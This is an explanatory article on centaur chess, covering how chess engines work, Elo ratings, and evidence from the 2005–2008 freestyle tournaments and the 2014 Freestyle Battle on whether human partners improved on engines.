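# Centaur chess and human collaboration with superhuman game engines

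## Engines, ratings and how a human contribution is measured

In centaur chess, a person and a computer program play as one side, and the person chooses each move. The program is an engine, which is software that plays chess or Go and can score any position or move. The combined side is called a centaur and may include several people and several engines. Centaur chess developed within freestyle chess, where players may use any help, including engines, databases and other people. ("Freestyle chess" now also refers to chess with a shuffled starting position, which is a different game.) *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) recounts that centaurs outperformed both the best people and the best engines playing alone in the freestyle tournaments of 2005 to 2008, even though the engines were already superhuman. A superhuman engine is stronger than the best human players in ordinary match play, but it still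 makes mistakes.

Human-engine teams lost their advantage as engines improved, until the person's contribution was hardly detectable in tournaments. In Go, professionals began to play better moves without help after programs had overtaken them. Chess and Go both leave a full record of every move and end in an undisputed result, so they are useful for studying how long people keep contributing to decisions that machines make well.

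### How an engine chooses a move

A classical chess engine combines a search function, which looks ahead through possible moves, with an evaluation function, which scores how good each position is (Plaat, 2026, *Learning to Play*). Positive scores favour White and negative scores favour Black. Alan Turing proposed both parts in a 1952 paper.

The simplest search is called minimax. Suppose White has two moves, A and B. After A, Black's replies lead to positions worth +3 and −5. After B they lead to positions worth +1 and 0. Black will pick the reply that is worst for White, so A is worth −5 and B is worth 0, and the engine plays B. It then repeats the exercise one half-move deeper, and again after that. White has 20 possible moves in the starting position alone, and the numbers multiply so fast that, by the estimate of Stockfish's developers, an engine examining millions of positions a second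 would get stuck at a depth of eight to ten half-moves. (Stockfish is a free, open-source program and currently the strongest chess engine.)

Engines search deeper by pruning, which means leaving branches out. Alpha-beta search does this safely. Once the engine has established that move B is worth 0, a single reply worth −5 is enough to reject move A, so it can skip Black's other replies to A. Engines also take a risk by skipping moves that look unpromising. At a depth of 50 half-moves, Stockfish 15.1 considered only about 1.5 moves per half-move on average. Its developers acknowledge that this pruning makes it overlook some short checkmates that a plain minimax search would have found sooner.

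For decades, programmers wrote chess engines' evaluation functions by hand. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how the 2016 version of Stockfish evaluated a position by adding up features such as material, mobility, pawn structure and king safety, each chosen and weighted by programmers. An engine of that kind contains only the chess knowledge its makers managed to turn into features and weights.

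The same paper introduced AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind that started with only the rules. A neural network takes in a position and puts out two things: a probability for each move, **p**, and a forecast of the result, v. A sampling method called Monte Carlo tree search uses both to explore the more promising lines, and ends with its own, better-informed probabilities, **π**. The program plays itself, records the result z (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss), and adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the quantity

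(z − v)² − **π** · log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises bad forecasts of the result. The second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those the search arrived at, so that the next search starts with better probabilities. The third keeps the parameters small. After four hours of training, AlphaZero had passed Stockfish. In a match of 100 games, the fully trained program won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It examined 80 thousand positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million.

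The two designs have since partly merged. Stockfish 12, released in 2020, kept alpha-beta search but made a small neural network its default evaluation. Its developers reported that it won at least ten times as many pairs of games against the previous version as it lost. For Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, they trained the network on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. Very little of the evaluation now comes from human ideas about what matters in chess.

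### When programs overtook people

The usual date for chess programs becoming superhuman is May 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* also uses this date. Deep Blue was a supercomputer with specialised chess chips that evaluated over 200 million positions a second. Kasparov had won their first match 4–2 the year before, according to the Internet Chess Club's *A Chronology of Computer Chess* (2025). The 1997 margin was only one point over six games, and whether programs were better than the best humans remained an open question for some years. In 2002 the next champion, Vladimir Kramnik, drew a match with the program Deep Fritz, according to Engadget's *Computer beats world chess champion, moving on to poker and go*.

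Deep Fritz won the rematch in Bonn in late 2006 by 4–2 (FIDE, *World Chess Champion Vladimir Kramnik vs. Deep Fritz*, 2006), and Kramnik did not win a game. Müller (2020), in *Historical riddle*, calls it the last big match between man and machine. Fox News reported that Deep Fritz was a commercial program running on a powerful personal computer, so 2006 is the better date for the kind of engine that a tournament player could have at home. AI Impacts found that the rating of the best program on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list, which is based on games between programs, rose almost in a straight line from 1984 to 2018. The largest jump, in 2008, was worth about four years of ordinary progress.

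Computers took longer to beat top players at Go than at chess. Go programs had stayed around strong amateur level for years, and experts thought professional strength was at least another decade away. Then in March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo, which combined Monte Carlo tree search with neural networks, beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul. It beat another champion, Ke Jie, in 2017. Plaat writes that Go players now study AlphaGo's games for ideas.

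### Elo ratings

Chess measures playing strength with the Elo rating, a number whose only meaning lies in differences. If D is a player's rating minus the opponent's, the player's expected score per game is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

For a difference of 40 points, the formula gives the higher-rated player an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−0.1)) = 1/1.794 = 0.557. In official play, FIDE (2023) uses a printed table. FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system* calls the formula "a close approximation" to that table.

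| Rating difference | Expected score by the formula | Points expected from 100 games | FIDE's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.557 | 55.7 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.640 | 64.0 | 0.64 |
| 400 | 0.909 | 90.9 | 0.92 |
| 800 | 0.990 | 99.0 | 1.00 |

After each game, a player's rating changes by a constant times the difference between the actual and expected scores. The constant is 10 for a player who has reached 2400, so such a player loses 10 × (0.64 − 0.5), or 1.4 points, for drawing with someone rated 100 points lower. The predicted scores are close but not exact. ChessBase's *The Elo rating system* reports that in 836 games between people exactly 400 points apart, the favourites scored 88.2%, a little less than either the formula or the table predicts.

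A win scores 1, a loss 0 and a draw one half, because each game has one point to divide between the players. Their expected scores must therefore add up to 1. Two equal players who drew every game would each average 0.5, which is what the formula gives for a rating difference of zero. Because a draw counts as half a win, an expected score does not specify how many games a player will win. AlphaZero's 28 wins and 72 draws come to 64 points out of 100, a gap of 100 Elo. A player with 64 wins and 36 losses would show the same gap.

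Draws shrink the rating differences between engines. Stockfish's developers give the example of an engine that wins 19 games, loses 2 and draws 79. It wins about 90% of the decisive games, but its overall score of 58.5% gives it a lead of only about 60 rating points. When top engines play from balanced openings at slower time limits, the draw rate approaches 100%. To reduce draws, testers start games from positions that already favour one side. Pohl (2026), who runs an independent test list, uses such openings, and 63% of his latest 27,000 games still ended in draws.

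### How far ahead engines are now

ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) puts Magnus Carlsen first on the human list in December 2026 with a rating of 2804, his lowest since November 2010. Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura were 12 points behind him. Pohl rates Stockfish 19 at 3905, about 1,100 points above Carlsen. By the rating formula, Carlsen would be expected to draw roughly one game in 280 against it and lose the rest.

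That figure is rough. A rating only compares players within one pool of opponents, and people and top engines no longer play each other under normal conditions. Pohl labels his numbers "Celo", for computer Elo, because he thinks they have no realistic human equivalents. An engine's rating also depends on the list. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026), published for a group of volunteer testers, gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 3829 in one form of chess with shuffled starting positions and 4093 in another. In *elo ratings in stockfish*, the engine developer Larry Kaufman treats it as common knowledge that engine lists exaggerate differences in human terms. Stockfish's developers point out that to put it on the human scale, a person would have to play it long enough to collect a handful of draws and wins.

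The developers of Stockfish 11 estimated in 2020 that the engine, running on an ordinary four-core processor, would match the human champion with a thousandth of the champion's thinking time. Stockfish has gained 94 rating points since the June 2023 version alone, by Pohl's measurements. The exact gap between engines and humans is uncertain, but no plausible correction to the ratings would close it.

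### What counts as a human contribution

The human contribution to a centaur's play is the team's result minus the result the same engine would have had alone, with the same hardware, time and opposition. Measuring it requires an engine-only entry, in which the engine plays the whole game without human intervention. A person still chooses and configures that engine beforehand, so the difference measures only what people add during play, not their preparation.

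A centaur's victory over a grandmaster does not measure the human's contribution. An engine rated 500 points above a grandmaster would be expected to score 95% on its own. If a human partner overruled it (played something other than its first choice) so unwisely that the team was 200 points weaker than the engine, the team would still be expected to score 85%, even though the human's contribution was negative. A match between two centaurs does not measure the contribution either. When Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played in León in 1998, each with a computer, the match could show which team was better, but not whether either man was improving on his machine, because no engine played alone.

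The same problem arises in research on AI outside games. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, distinguish human augmentation, where the team beats the person alone, from synergy (which other authors call complementarity), where the team beats both the person and the AI alone. In one experiment they discuss, people asked to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people using the AI 69%, which is augmentation without complementarity. With bird photographs, the AI again scored 73%, but people alone scored 81% and the two together 90%, so they achieved complementarity. When the machine is the stronger member, as in every chess case since 2006, any positive human contribution is complementarity. When the person is stronger, a team can beat the machine and still do worse than the person alone, so a positive human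 contribution does not guarantee complementarity.

Few studies collect the numbers needed to measure what a human adds to an AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, gathered 1,955 measured effects from 420 papers, but only 171 of those effects came with a result for the AI alone. In those 171, teams did worse than their better member by 0.35 standard deviations on average. Across the whole set, teams did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. The second figure alone would suggest that collaboration works, but the first is needed to choose between a team and its better member. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, recommends including the person, the engine and the team in the same comparison wherever possible.

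Even with the right comparison, a small human contribution is hard to detect. Suppose a person adds 40 rating points to an engine. Against an engine as strong as its own, the team's expected score rises from 0.500 to 0.557 per game. Over a ten-game tournament, that adds 0.57 of a point, or about one draw turned into a win. Chance typically changes a ten-game score by more than that, even when four games in five are drawn. Engine developers play tens of thousands of games to measure differences of this size, far more than any tournament with human players can include. A single new engine release can also add about 40 points. In its developers' tests, Stockfish 19 gained up to 44 points over a version about seven months older. A centaur 40 points stronger than the old engine would be roughly level with the new one playing alone.

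Whether people play better unaided after learning from engines is a separate question from whether they improve a team with an engine. It can be answered by comparing people's own moves before and after they study with engines, perhaps using an engine to judge the moves. If every grandmaster gained 100 points from this study, they would still be about 1,000 points behind the engines and might have nothing to add to an engine's choice of move. A person can also improve a team through skill at handling engines without becoming any better at chess.

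The freestyle tournaments, including a late one in 2014, help measure the human contribution because centaurs and engine-only entries played in the same events. Correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and the international federation permits engines, provides less direct evidence because it has no engine-only entrants. The study of professional Go moves before and after AlphaGo concerns unaided play, so it cannot settle whether a professional would improve on the program's decisions. The discovery that people could exploit a weakness in superhuman Go programs is also relevant to the human contribution, because a person can only add to an engine's play where the engine still makes mistakes.

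## The freestyle tournaments of 2005 to 2008

### Advanced Chess at León

Freestyle chess grew out of Advanced Chess, a more restricted game that Kasparov proposed in the late 1990s. In Advanced Chess, both players consult a computer during the game but get no help from other people. Kasparov expected this to produce better chess. ChessBase's *A history of cheating in chess (4)* quotes him as saying that a computer would have let him check a risky move within minutes and given him the confidence to play it.

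Kasparov and Topalov played the first match in León, Spain, in June 1998. It had six games, with an hour for each player per game. According to *The First "Advanced" or "Freestyle" or "Centaur" Human & Computer Chess Event*, Kasparov used Fritz 5 and Topalov used ChessBase 7.0, a database program that could call up engines, and they agreed to consult their databases of past games in only two of the six games. The match ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov heavily without computers shortly before. Kasparov then won a blitz play-off without computers. The Independent dismissed the match as futile and thought only the play-off had decent chess. A year later, Viswanathan Anand beat Anatoly Karpov 5–1. The Independent noted that Anand was completely at home with computers and Karpov was not, so the score partly reflects skill at operating a chess program.

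The León events continued until 2002, still with no engine playing alone for comparison. If the two machines in 1998 were equally strong, the 3–3 score would be expected whether each man had made his machine 100 rating points stronger or 100 points weaker.

### The first PAL/CSS tournament

A series of online tournaments that began in 2005 provided the missing comparison. The PAL Group, an Abu Dhabi company, paid for them, and the German magazine *Computerschach & Spiele* (CSS) organised them on ChessBase's Playchess server. Entrants could use any help they liked or let an engine play by itself.

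ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reports that 48 entrants from 20 countries played a qualifier for the first tournament. Eleven of them advanced to the main tournament, where grandmasters, International Masters (one title lower) and leading computer teams joined them in a starting field of 43. Each side had 60 minutes per game plus 15 seconds per move. After eight rounds and a tie-break, the top eight entered a knockout of four-game matches.

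Most people expected Hydra, the PAL Group's own chess computer, to win. It was built on special-purpose hardware, and the company entered two versions. The 16-processor version played without human intervention, scored 3½ out of 8 and finished 24th. The 32-processor version, with a person who could intervene, scored 4 and finished 16th. Neither reached the quarter-finals. The extra half point is almost no evidence of what the human contributed, because the second version had twice the processors and ran new software that the team had installed two days earlier and not fully tested.

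Dieb Fritz, an engine-only entry, did better on a much smaller machine, a four-processor server that its owner normally used for design work. It scored 5 out of 8 and got through the tie-break, then lost in the quarter-final to the grandmaster Vladimir Kosyrev, who was working with a computer. ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) gives one of their games. Dieb Fritz let its central pawns get stuck on the same colour of square as its bishop, which restricted the bishop, and Kosyrev exchanged pieces until that weakness decided the endgame. The commentator thought that only a person could have planned so far ahead.

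Six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players with computers. ChessBase concluded that this combination was generally much stronger than even vastly superior hardware without human help. Its report did not include the number of entries of each kind that had started, which was needed to support that conclusion.

The remaining quarter-finalist was an unknown entry called ZackS. It had won the qualifier with 6 out of 7 and the main tournament with 6½ out of 8, each time a full point ahead of the field, and spectators suspected that Kasparov was behind it. In the knockout, ZackS beat the International Master Jörg Blauert, then Kosyrev, and won the final 2½–1½ against the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov. Dobrov had the help of a colleague rated over 2600. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) identified the winners as two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven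 Cramton and Zackary Stephen, with US ratings of 1685 and 1398. Playing alone against a grandmaster rated 2500, Cramton could have expected to score roughly one point in 110 games.

### How ZackS worked

Cramton and Stephen explained their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They had three ordinary computers, one borrowed from Cramton's father. They mainly used the engines Shredder 8 and Fritz 8, and occasionally Junior 7 and Gambit Tiger. For each move, they first picked candidates, usually three or fewer, either from their own experience of similar positions or because the engines agreed on them. Each man then explored different candidates with an engine. When one found a strong continuation, they examined it together and compared the engines' evaluations.

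They spent much more time preparing than playing. Stephen, a statistician, had run more than 10,000 engine games on Playchess, and the two believed they knew which kinds of position each engine misjudged. They also believed they could see past the horizon effect, an engine's inability to account for anything beyond the depth it has searched.

The third game of the final, the only one of the four with a winner, shows both preparation and judgement. Dobrov had surprised Stephen's team in the opening of the first game, so they switched to a different line, which Stephen had tested in hundreds of engine games. On move 16 they played a pawn advance that he had found in a correspondence game a few months earlier. Because time was added for each move, they now had two minutes more than at the start, while Dobrov had about 54 minutes left.

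On move 23, Cramton and Stephen overruled their engines. Almost every engine recommended advancing the pawn in front of White's king. They retreated the queen instead, because they thought Black would then have to misplace his own queen before he could push his central pawns. They advanced the pawn a move later. Four moves after the queen retreat, Fritz 8 still rated Black's position as slightly better. By move 34, nearly any engine could calculate a forced win for White.

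The opening advantage does not count as a human contribution as defined here, since an engine-only entry could have followed the same moves from its opening book. The queen retreat might count, but to find out, someone would have to play the position many times from move 23, both with the retreat and with the engines' choice, and compare the results.

The method also failed at times. Against Blauert, they could not clearly judge one pawn move, chose badly and nearly lost. In the next game they gained an advantage over him, but argued about how to continue and lost it. They blamed the short time limit, which left complicated positions unresolved.

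### The later champions

Seven more events followed between March 2006 and April 2008. Most had a large main tournament and, some weeks later, a final in which eight or ten qualifiers all played each other. Much of what is known about them comes from Arno Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster who reported on the series, played in it and openly wanted it to succeed. His *Freestyle* (Nickel, 2008) lists the first seven champions.

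| Event | Champion | Who was behind it | Best engine-only results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2005) | ZackS | Two amateurs, rated 1685 and 1398 | Dieb Fritz reached the quarter-finals |
| 2 (spring 2006) | Zor_champ | An experienced engine user with Hydra | Vvarkey won the main tournament; Relic came third in the final |
| 3 (summer 2006) | Rajlich | Two International Masters and a grandmaster | None reported |
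| 4 (autumn 2006) | Xakru | An International Master and a player rated 2276 | Nebula won the main tournament; Nebula and Jazzled shared third in the final |
| 5 (March 2007) | Flying Saucers | One club player, rated 2163 | Two qualified, then switched to centaur play |
| 6 (June 2007) | Rajlich | Two International Masters | Mission Control won the main tournament and came sixth in the final |
| 7 (September 2007) | Ibermax | A team under Anson Williams, who had no chess rating | Organisers no longer allowed unattended engines |

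The seven champions of these tournaments were probably all centaurs, as people often say, although the second, Zor_champ, is a doubtful case. Hydra had played alone under that handle in 2005, and in 2006 its operator had it running on 64 processors. ChessBase's *$16,000 up for grabs in computer-assisted play* (2006) describes the operator as a centaur who used several engines critically and did not rely entirely on Hydra, but presents this partly as an assumption. Nobody outside the team knew which moves were Hydra's, and months later Nickel's *Fall of Favourites at 4th PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* still repeated rumours about how the operator worked.

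The claim is wrong about the main tournaments, which had far more entrants. Engine-only entries won the second, fourth and sixth. In the second, the programmer Vigi Varkey let the engine Rybka play by itself on a single ordinary processor and scored 7½ out of 8, 1½ points ahead of everyone else. Only two of the about thirty titled players qualified for the final.

Nickel (2006), in *Freestyle tournament*, counted 146 participants in that second event, of whom 24 let their engines play throughout without intervening. At least three of these 24 reached the eight-player final, or one in eight, compared with at most five of the other 122, or about one in 24. Engine-only entries were therefore roughly three times as likely to qualify.

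In the fourth event, by contrast, engine-only entries took only two of the ten places in the final, although Dagh Nielsen, the Danish mathematician who played as Flying Saucers, estimated that they made up 30% to 50% of the field. Nickel (2007) reported in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* that about half the participants in the sixth event let their engines play automatically, as did five of the ten qualifiers. Over the three events, human intervention gave no consistent advantage in reaching the final.

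### Why engines did worse in the finals

Engine-only entries did worse in the finals than in the main tournaments. The clearest case is Mission Control, which ran Rybka on 32 processors. It won the sixth main tournament with 6½ out of 8 but scored only 4 out of 9 in the final. Nickel attributed such drops to the loss of surprise. In the main tournament, opponents often did not know whether they faced a centaur or an engine, let alone which one. Before a final, they could look up the entry's games and prepare.

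*Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) analyses Mission Control's first game in the final, which shows how such preparation worked. The centaur Flyingfatman chose a sharp, fashionable opening and on move 21 played a fairly new move that was not in Mission Control's opening book. The engine kept playing quickly. Three moves later, after a short analysis with its own engine, Flyingfatman found a quiet bishop move that worked only because White could give up a rook for a knight on move 30. That idea was beyond Mission Control's search horizon at the time. The engine found it two or three moves later, after which its operator resigned.

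Even here, preparation and intervention during play are hard to separate. The opening trap could have come from a book, while the decision to stop and search on move 24 came during the game. Some entries also changed type. Both engine-only qualifiers for the fifth final switched to centaur play. In *Freestyle Chess* (2007), Nickel thought they did this because they did not trust an automatic engine against prepared opponents. One shared third place and the other finished last. Nickel classed all the top four in the sixth final as centaurs, but the fourth, Klosterfrau, had intervened in only two of its nine games.

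The margins were small. Draws made up 75% of the games in the third final and 60% to 67% in the next three, so one result could change the order. In the fourth final, Xakru scored 6 out of 9. Nickel (2006), in *The Freestyle Champion is Xakru, dammit!*, called the centaurs' dominance "clear, but lucky" and pointed out that the engine-only Nebula would have caught up with Xakru if it had won its last game instead of losing it.

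The organisers also adjusted the conditions to help people. Each side in the second event had 45 minutes plus 5 seconds a move. After engines did so well, the organisers returned to the 2005 time control of 60 minutes plus 15 seconds. Nickel (2006) explained in *Zor-Champ wins Freestyle Tournament* that this was meant to let people play a more constructive part against the engines. The seventh event allowed 90 minutes plus 30 seconds. From then on, entrants also had to enter every move by hand, because crashes and lost connections had kept interrupting automatic play. An operator could still copy the engine's moves, but it became harder to tell who was doing so. The 2014 event separated the two kinds of entry again.

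The eighth event drew more than 90 entries. ChessBase reported that none of the earlier champions' teams reached the final, although Cramton qualified under another name. Two entries, Moro Gamgee and Flyingfatman, finished the main tournament level on 6½ out of 9. Moro Gamgee was reportedly a computer-chess specialist working with the author of Rybka's opening book. Draws and very short games each made up a larger share of games than before.

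### Does a better process beat a stronger player?

Kasparov later argued from ZackS's victory that a weak human with a machine and a better process beats both a strong machine alone and a strong human with a machine and a worse process. This rule became far better known than the tournaments. He had been more cautious soon after the event. Nickel recalls that Kasparov's magazine column about it treated the win as an exception, though one that showed how much was possible with computers.

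A four-game knockout match is weak evidence for any such rule. If half the games are draws and a coin toss breaks ties, then by the rating formula a team 50 points weaker than its opponent would advance about 35% of the time. ZackS won the final by a single decisive game. But luck in the knockout cannot explain the whole run, because the team had already scored 12½ out of 15 in the two earlier stages.

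ZackS's later results were more ordinary. It scored 4 out of 8 and came 63rd in the second main tournament, seventh of ten in the fifth final, and 54th in the sixth main tournament. Nickel's freestyle rating list of July 2007, based on 2,445 games, put ZackS 33rd with 2616 points from 65 games. The Rajlich team had 2740. The two amateurs were rated above two grandmasters who took part, Tony Kosten and Petr Hába, who had 2560 each. This supports a modest version of Kasparov's claim, in which two weak players with engines could compete with grandmasters. It does not show that their process was the best available, or that they had an edge over a strong engine.

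Vvarkey, Varkey's engine-only entry, was first on the same list with 2754 points from 15 games. The statistical error on so few games is about plus or minus 75 points, so Vvarkey's 14-point lead over the Rajlich team is well within that error. The second main tournament also shows how much a short event can mislead. More than a dozen entries registered with the same version of Rybka, and in ChessBase's table (2006), the scores of those that played all eight games range from 3 to 7½. Opening books and hardware account for some of the spread, but chance alone typically moves an eight-game score by about a point.

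Hardware does not explain why ZackS won while Hydra, which had far more of it, failed to qualify. It is harder to rule out as an explanation for later champions' wins. Nickel credits all seven champions with strong hardware, good opening books and advanced knowledge of engines. These traits explain their success only if the losers lacked them, and by Nickel's account most entrants had one or two fast dual-core computers from 2006 on. Nielsen played both of his finals with the help of a four-core machine lent to him by Vasik Rajlich, a fellow competitor and the developer of Rybka. After the first final, Nielsen wrote that he would not have stood much chance without the extra hardware.

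Using several engines may also help, however skilled the person choosing between them. The mathematician Ingo Althöfer had already tried this with 3-Hirn ("triple brain"), in which two programs each proposed a move and a person picked one. He reported that an amateur could raise the strength of much stronger programs by more than a class (usually 200 rating points). This is better evidence for a weak human's contribution than ZackS's win, because it compares the team with the programs. It also suggests that part of ZackS's strength came from having both Shredder and Fritz to choose between. But Nielsen won the fifth event with Rybka alone, running one copy to search the best line deeply and another to show two to four alternatives. He thought that knowing one engine's weaknesses well was more useful than consulting a second engine.

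The weakest part of the formula is the word "process". ZackS described how it worked, but Dobrov's team published no comparable account, so the only sign that its process was worse is that it lost. Testing the rule would require describing the processes before the games, giving the teams equal machines and engines, and having players of different strengths use each process. The freestyle events did none of this. Their results do show that a chess title was neither necessary nor sufficient for winning. Three of the first seven winning teams included an International Master or a grandmaster, while many other titled players failed to reach a final.

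### Measuring the moves instead of the results

Each event had so few games that the results are limited evidence of how well entrants played. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan evaluated their moves instead in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, a study he rebuilt in 2013. He used Stockfish 4 to analyse the games to a depth of 19 half-moves. He counted one entrant's moves in one event as a performance and scored each performance that had at least 100 moves. The eight PAL/CSS tournaments gave 850 performances in total.

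Regan compared them with 849 computer performances from the same years. Half came from international computer tournaments and half from long matches run by CEGT, a group that tests engines. He split the CEGT matches into ten-game pieces to make them comparable. He then ranked the 1,699 performances in three ways: by how often the player chose Stockfish's preferred move, by the average loss per move in Stockfish's evaluation, and by the same loss scaled to how uneven the position already was. The scaling accounts for players making larger errors when one side is well ahead. He left out positions in which either side led by more than three pawns.

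If the two groups were equally good, each would take about half of the top places. In the ranking by agreement with Stockfish, the freestyle group took 8 of the top 10 places, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. In the rankings by average error, raw or scaled, it took just under half of the top places.

The measures can rank two sides differently because agreement counts every departure from Stockfish's choice equally, while average error depends on how much each departure loses. Suppose one side plays 100 moves and agrees with Stockfish on 60, and its other 40 moves each lose a tenth of a pawn. Its average error is 0.040 pawns. Another side agrees on only 55 of 100 moves, but its other 45 lose 0.06 pawns each, so its average error is lower, at 0.027. A single move that loses three pawns adds 0.03 to the average over 100 moves but lowers the agreement rate by only one percentage point.

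Regan traced the disagreement to the CEGT matches, where engines had a much lower average error than in the other computer events. CEGT engines also had more time, with 120 minutes for their first 40 moves compared with 70 for a freestyle entrant at the usual rate. Human accidents may have added to freestyle's average error. *Rajlich Team won the third Freestyle tournament* (Nickel, 2006) describes how one entrant in the third final twice dropped a piece on the wrong square with the mouse, and the first slip turned an equal position into a lost one. Teams that looked for moves that several engines agreed on may also have ended up with moves that another engine would choose, which would raise their agreement with that engine without making their play stronger.

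Using Stockfish avoided a possible bias in Regan's earlier version of the study, which had used Rybka 3. Many freestyle teams had played with older versions of Rybka, so Rybka 3 might have favoured their moves. But Stockfish usually spent less than 20 seconds on a move, much less time than the players had, so it could mark down a move that was better than its own choice. Regan argued that such an analysis still tracks the overall quality of play.

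A larger problem with reading the study as a victory for centaurs is that its freestyle group included engine-only entries. The group covered the entire PAL/CSS series, including Vvarkey, Mission Control and the other engine-only entries, which made up about half the field in the sixth event. The 85 places therefore belong to both centaurs and engines playing alone. To measure the human contribution, researchers would have to divide the 850 performances by whether a person or an engine chose the moves, and then compare entries that used the same engine on similar hardware.

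## The 2014 Freestyle Battle and the end of the format

By 2014 Arno Nickel was directing freestyle events on another server, InfinityChess, and he thought it was no longer clear what a person could add to an engine. That year's Freestyle Battle provides the best direct comparison of centaurs and engines. Thirty invited players each played all the others once, over 29 rounds between 4 February and 11 April, with 90 minutes per game plus 15 seconds per move. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) covers the first 18 rounds and gives a separate score for games between centaurs and engines, which the reports on the earlier series did not.

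Before each round, entrants chose whether to play as centaurs, entering every move by hand, or to let an engine play automatically with a prepared opening book. Sixteen always played as centaurs. Nine usually did, but let an engine play when they had other obligations. Three mostly let their engines play, and two always did.

### The score after 18 rounds

Centaurs had played 96 games against engines, winning 24, drawing 59 and losing 13. They led 53.5 to 42.5, a score of 55.7%, which is equivalent to a lead of about 40 Elo points.

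The standard error shows how far chance typically moves such a score:

variance per game = (24 × 1² + 59 × 0.5² + 13 × 0²)/96 − 0.557² = 0.093

standard error = √(0.093/96) = 0.031

The centaurs scored 55.7%, which is 1.8 standard errors above an even score (the standard error was 3.1 percentage points). If the two groups were equally strong, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 7% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the centaurs' rating advantage runs from roughly −3 to +84 points.

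The centaurs also had White, and therefore the first move, more often than the engines did.

| Centaurs playing | Games | Wins | Draws | Losses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 54 | 20 | 30 | 4 | 64.8% |
| Black | 42 | 4 | 29 | 9 | 44.0% |

If both colours count equally, the centaurs' score falls to 54.4%. That is a lead of about 31 Elo points, or 1.5 standard errors.

Because 20 of the 24 wins came with White, Nickel concluded that centaurs gained mainly by exploiting opening advantages, but the scores do not support this. Both groups did better with White, and centaurs outscored engines by 8.8 percentage points with White (64.8% against 56.0%) and by the same margin with Black (44.0% against 35.2%). In games between two groups these gaps are always equal, because every point that one group drops with Black is a point that the other gains with White, so the scores cannot show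 that centaurs used White better than engines did.

The result also depended on which engine the centaurs faced.

| Engine playing alone | Games | Wins | Draws | Losses | Engine's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 48 | 8 | 26 | 14 | 43.8% |
| Cryptic | 30 | 4 | 22 | 4 | 50.0% |
| Houdini 4 | 13 | 0 | 8 | 5 | 30.8% |
| Komodo | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 50.0% |

Cryptic was a private engine that two entrants from Abu Dhabi ran on unusually powerful machines. Centaurs only broke even against it, and their whole lead came from games against Stockfish and Houdini. Thirty games are too few to establish that Cryptic was harder to beat, but if it was, hardware is a plausible reason. Centaurs usually had two computers analysing and could consult several engines, so the 40 points include the benefit of that equipment as well as whatever human judgement added.

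Anson Williams, who had won the seventh PAL/CSS event, took the title with a team of helpers. The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014) gives his final score as 20½ out of 29, ahead of Alvin Alcala with 19½ and Uwe Märtens with 19. The final table does not separate games by mode, so it cannot be used to update the score between centaurs and engines. If games between centaurs and engines had stayed as common as in the first 18 rounds, the full tournament would have had about 158 of them, and the same 55.7% score would have put the centaurs 2.4 standard errors ahead.

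### Where people helped and where they hurt

Nickel listed five strengths of centaurs. They were more flexible in choosing a strategy for the middle and end of the game, often starting from the opening. They could compare engines that contradicted each other and aim for positions that the opposing engine was known to misjudge. They could also run several computers and divide the analysis among helpers if the team worked well together.

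Alcala prepared specifically for the entry akhtar. Akhtar was predictable because it played automatically, and it had already lost a game in the French Defence. *Portrait of Alvin Alcala* says he prepared for the same opening and chose a third move that he thought gave better winning chances against an engine than his usual one. Like ZackS's prepared openings, this does not count as a human contribution during play.

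The disadvantages Nickel listed mostly involved time. A centaur needed time to operate the programs and compare their output. An engine playing alone answered instantly while in its opening book and gained 15 seconds on every move, so 20 book moves gave it five extra minutes for the rest of the game. It also kept calculating during the opponent's turn, so it could reply at once if the opponent played the expected move. Because nobody interrupted its search, it sometimes found a key move that centaurs had underestimated or overlooked.

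People also made clerical errors. *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders* (Molina, 2014), by Juan Molina, who finished sixth as Ozymandias, lists 15 games affected by mouse slips, wrongly entered moves, needless resignations, software bugs and similar accidents. He thought the accident had clearly changed the result in five of them. In one, a player entered a queen move that let akhtar checkmate immediately in a game that should have been drawn. An engine playing automatically does not make such slips, so they count against the human contribution. After allowing for the accidents, Molina found the first two players only 20 to 30 Elo points ahead of the third.

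### A win that the engines scored as a draw

A game from round 9 shows how a person with several engines could still go wrong. Erdogan Günes, playing Black under the name Erdo, was attacking the king of William Fuller, who played under the name Takker. On move 34, Günes could move a rook, which would lead to an exchange of queens and rooks and a level endgame, or he could give check with his queen and keep attacking. Several engines scored both moves at or close to zero, meaning a draw. Günes trusted them and traded into the level endgame, but the check would have won.

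The win depended on a sacrifice two moves after the check. Black leaves a rook in the corner to be captured and pushes a pawn to within one square of promotion. White takes the rook but then cannot cope with two advanced black pawns. The sacrifice takes about ten moves to pay off, so a shorter search shows only the lost rook.

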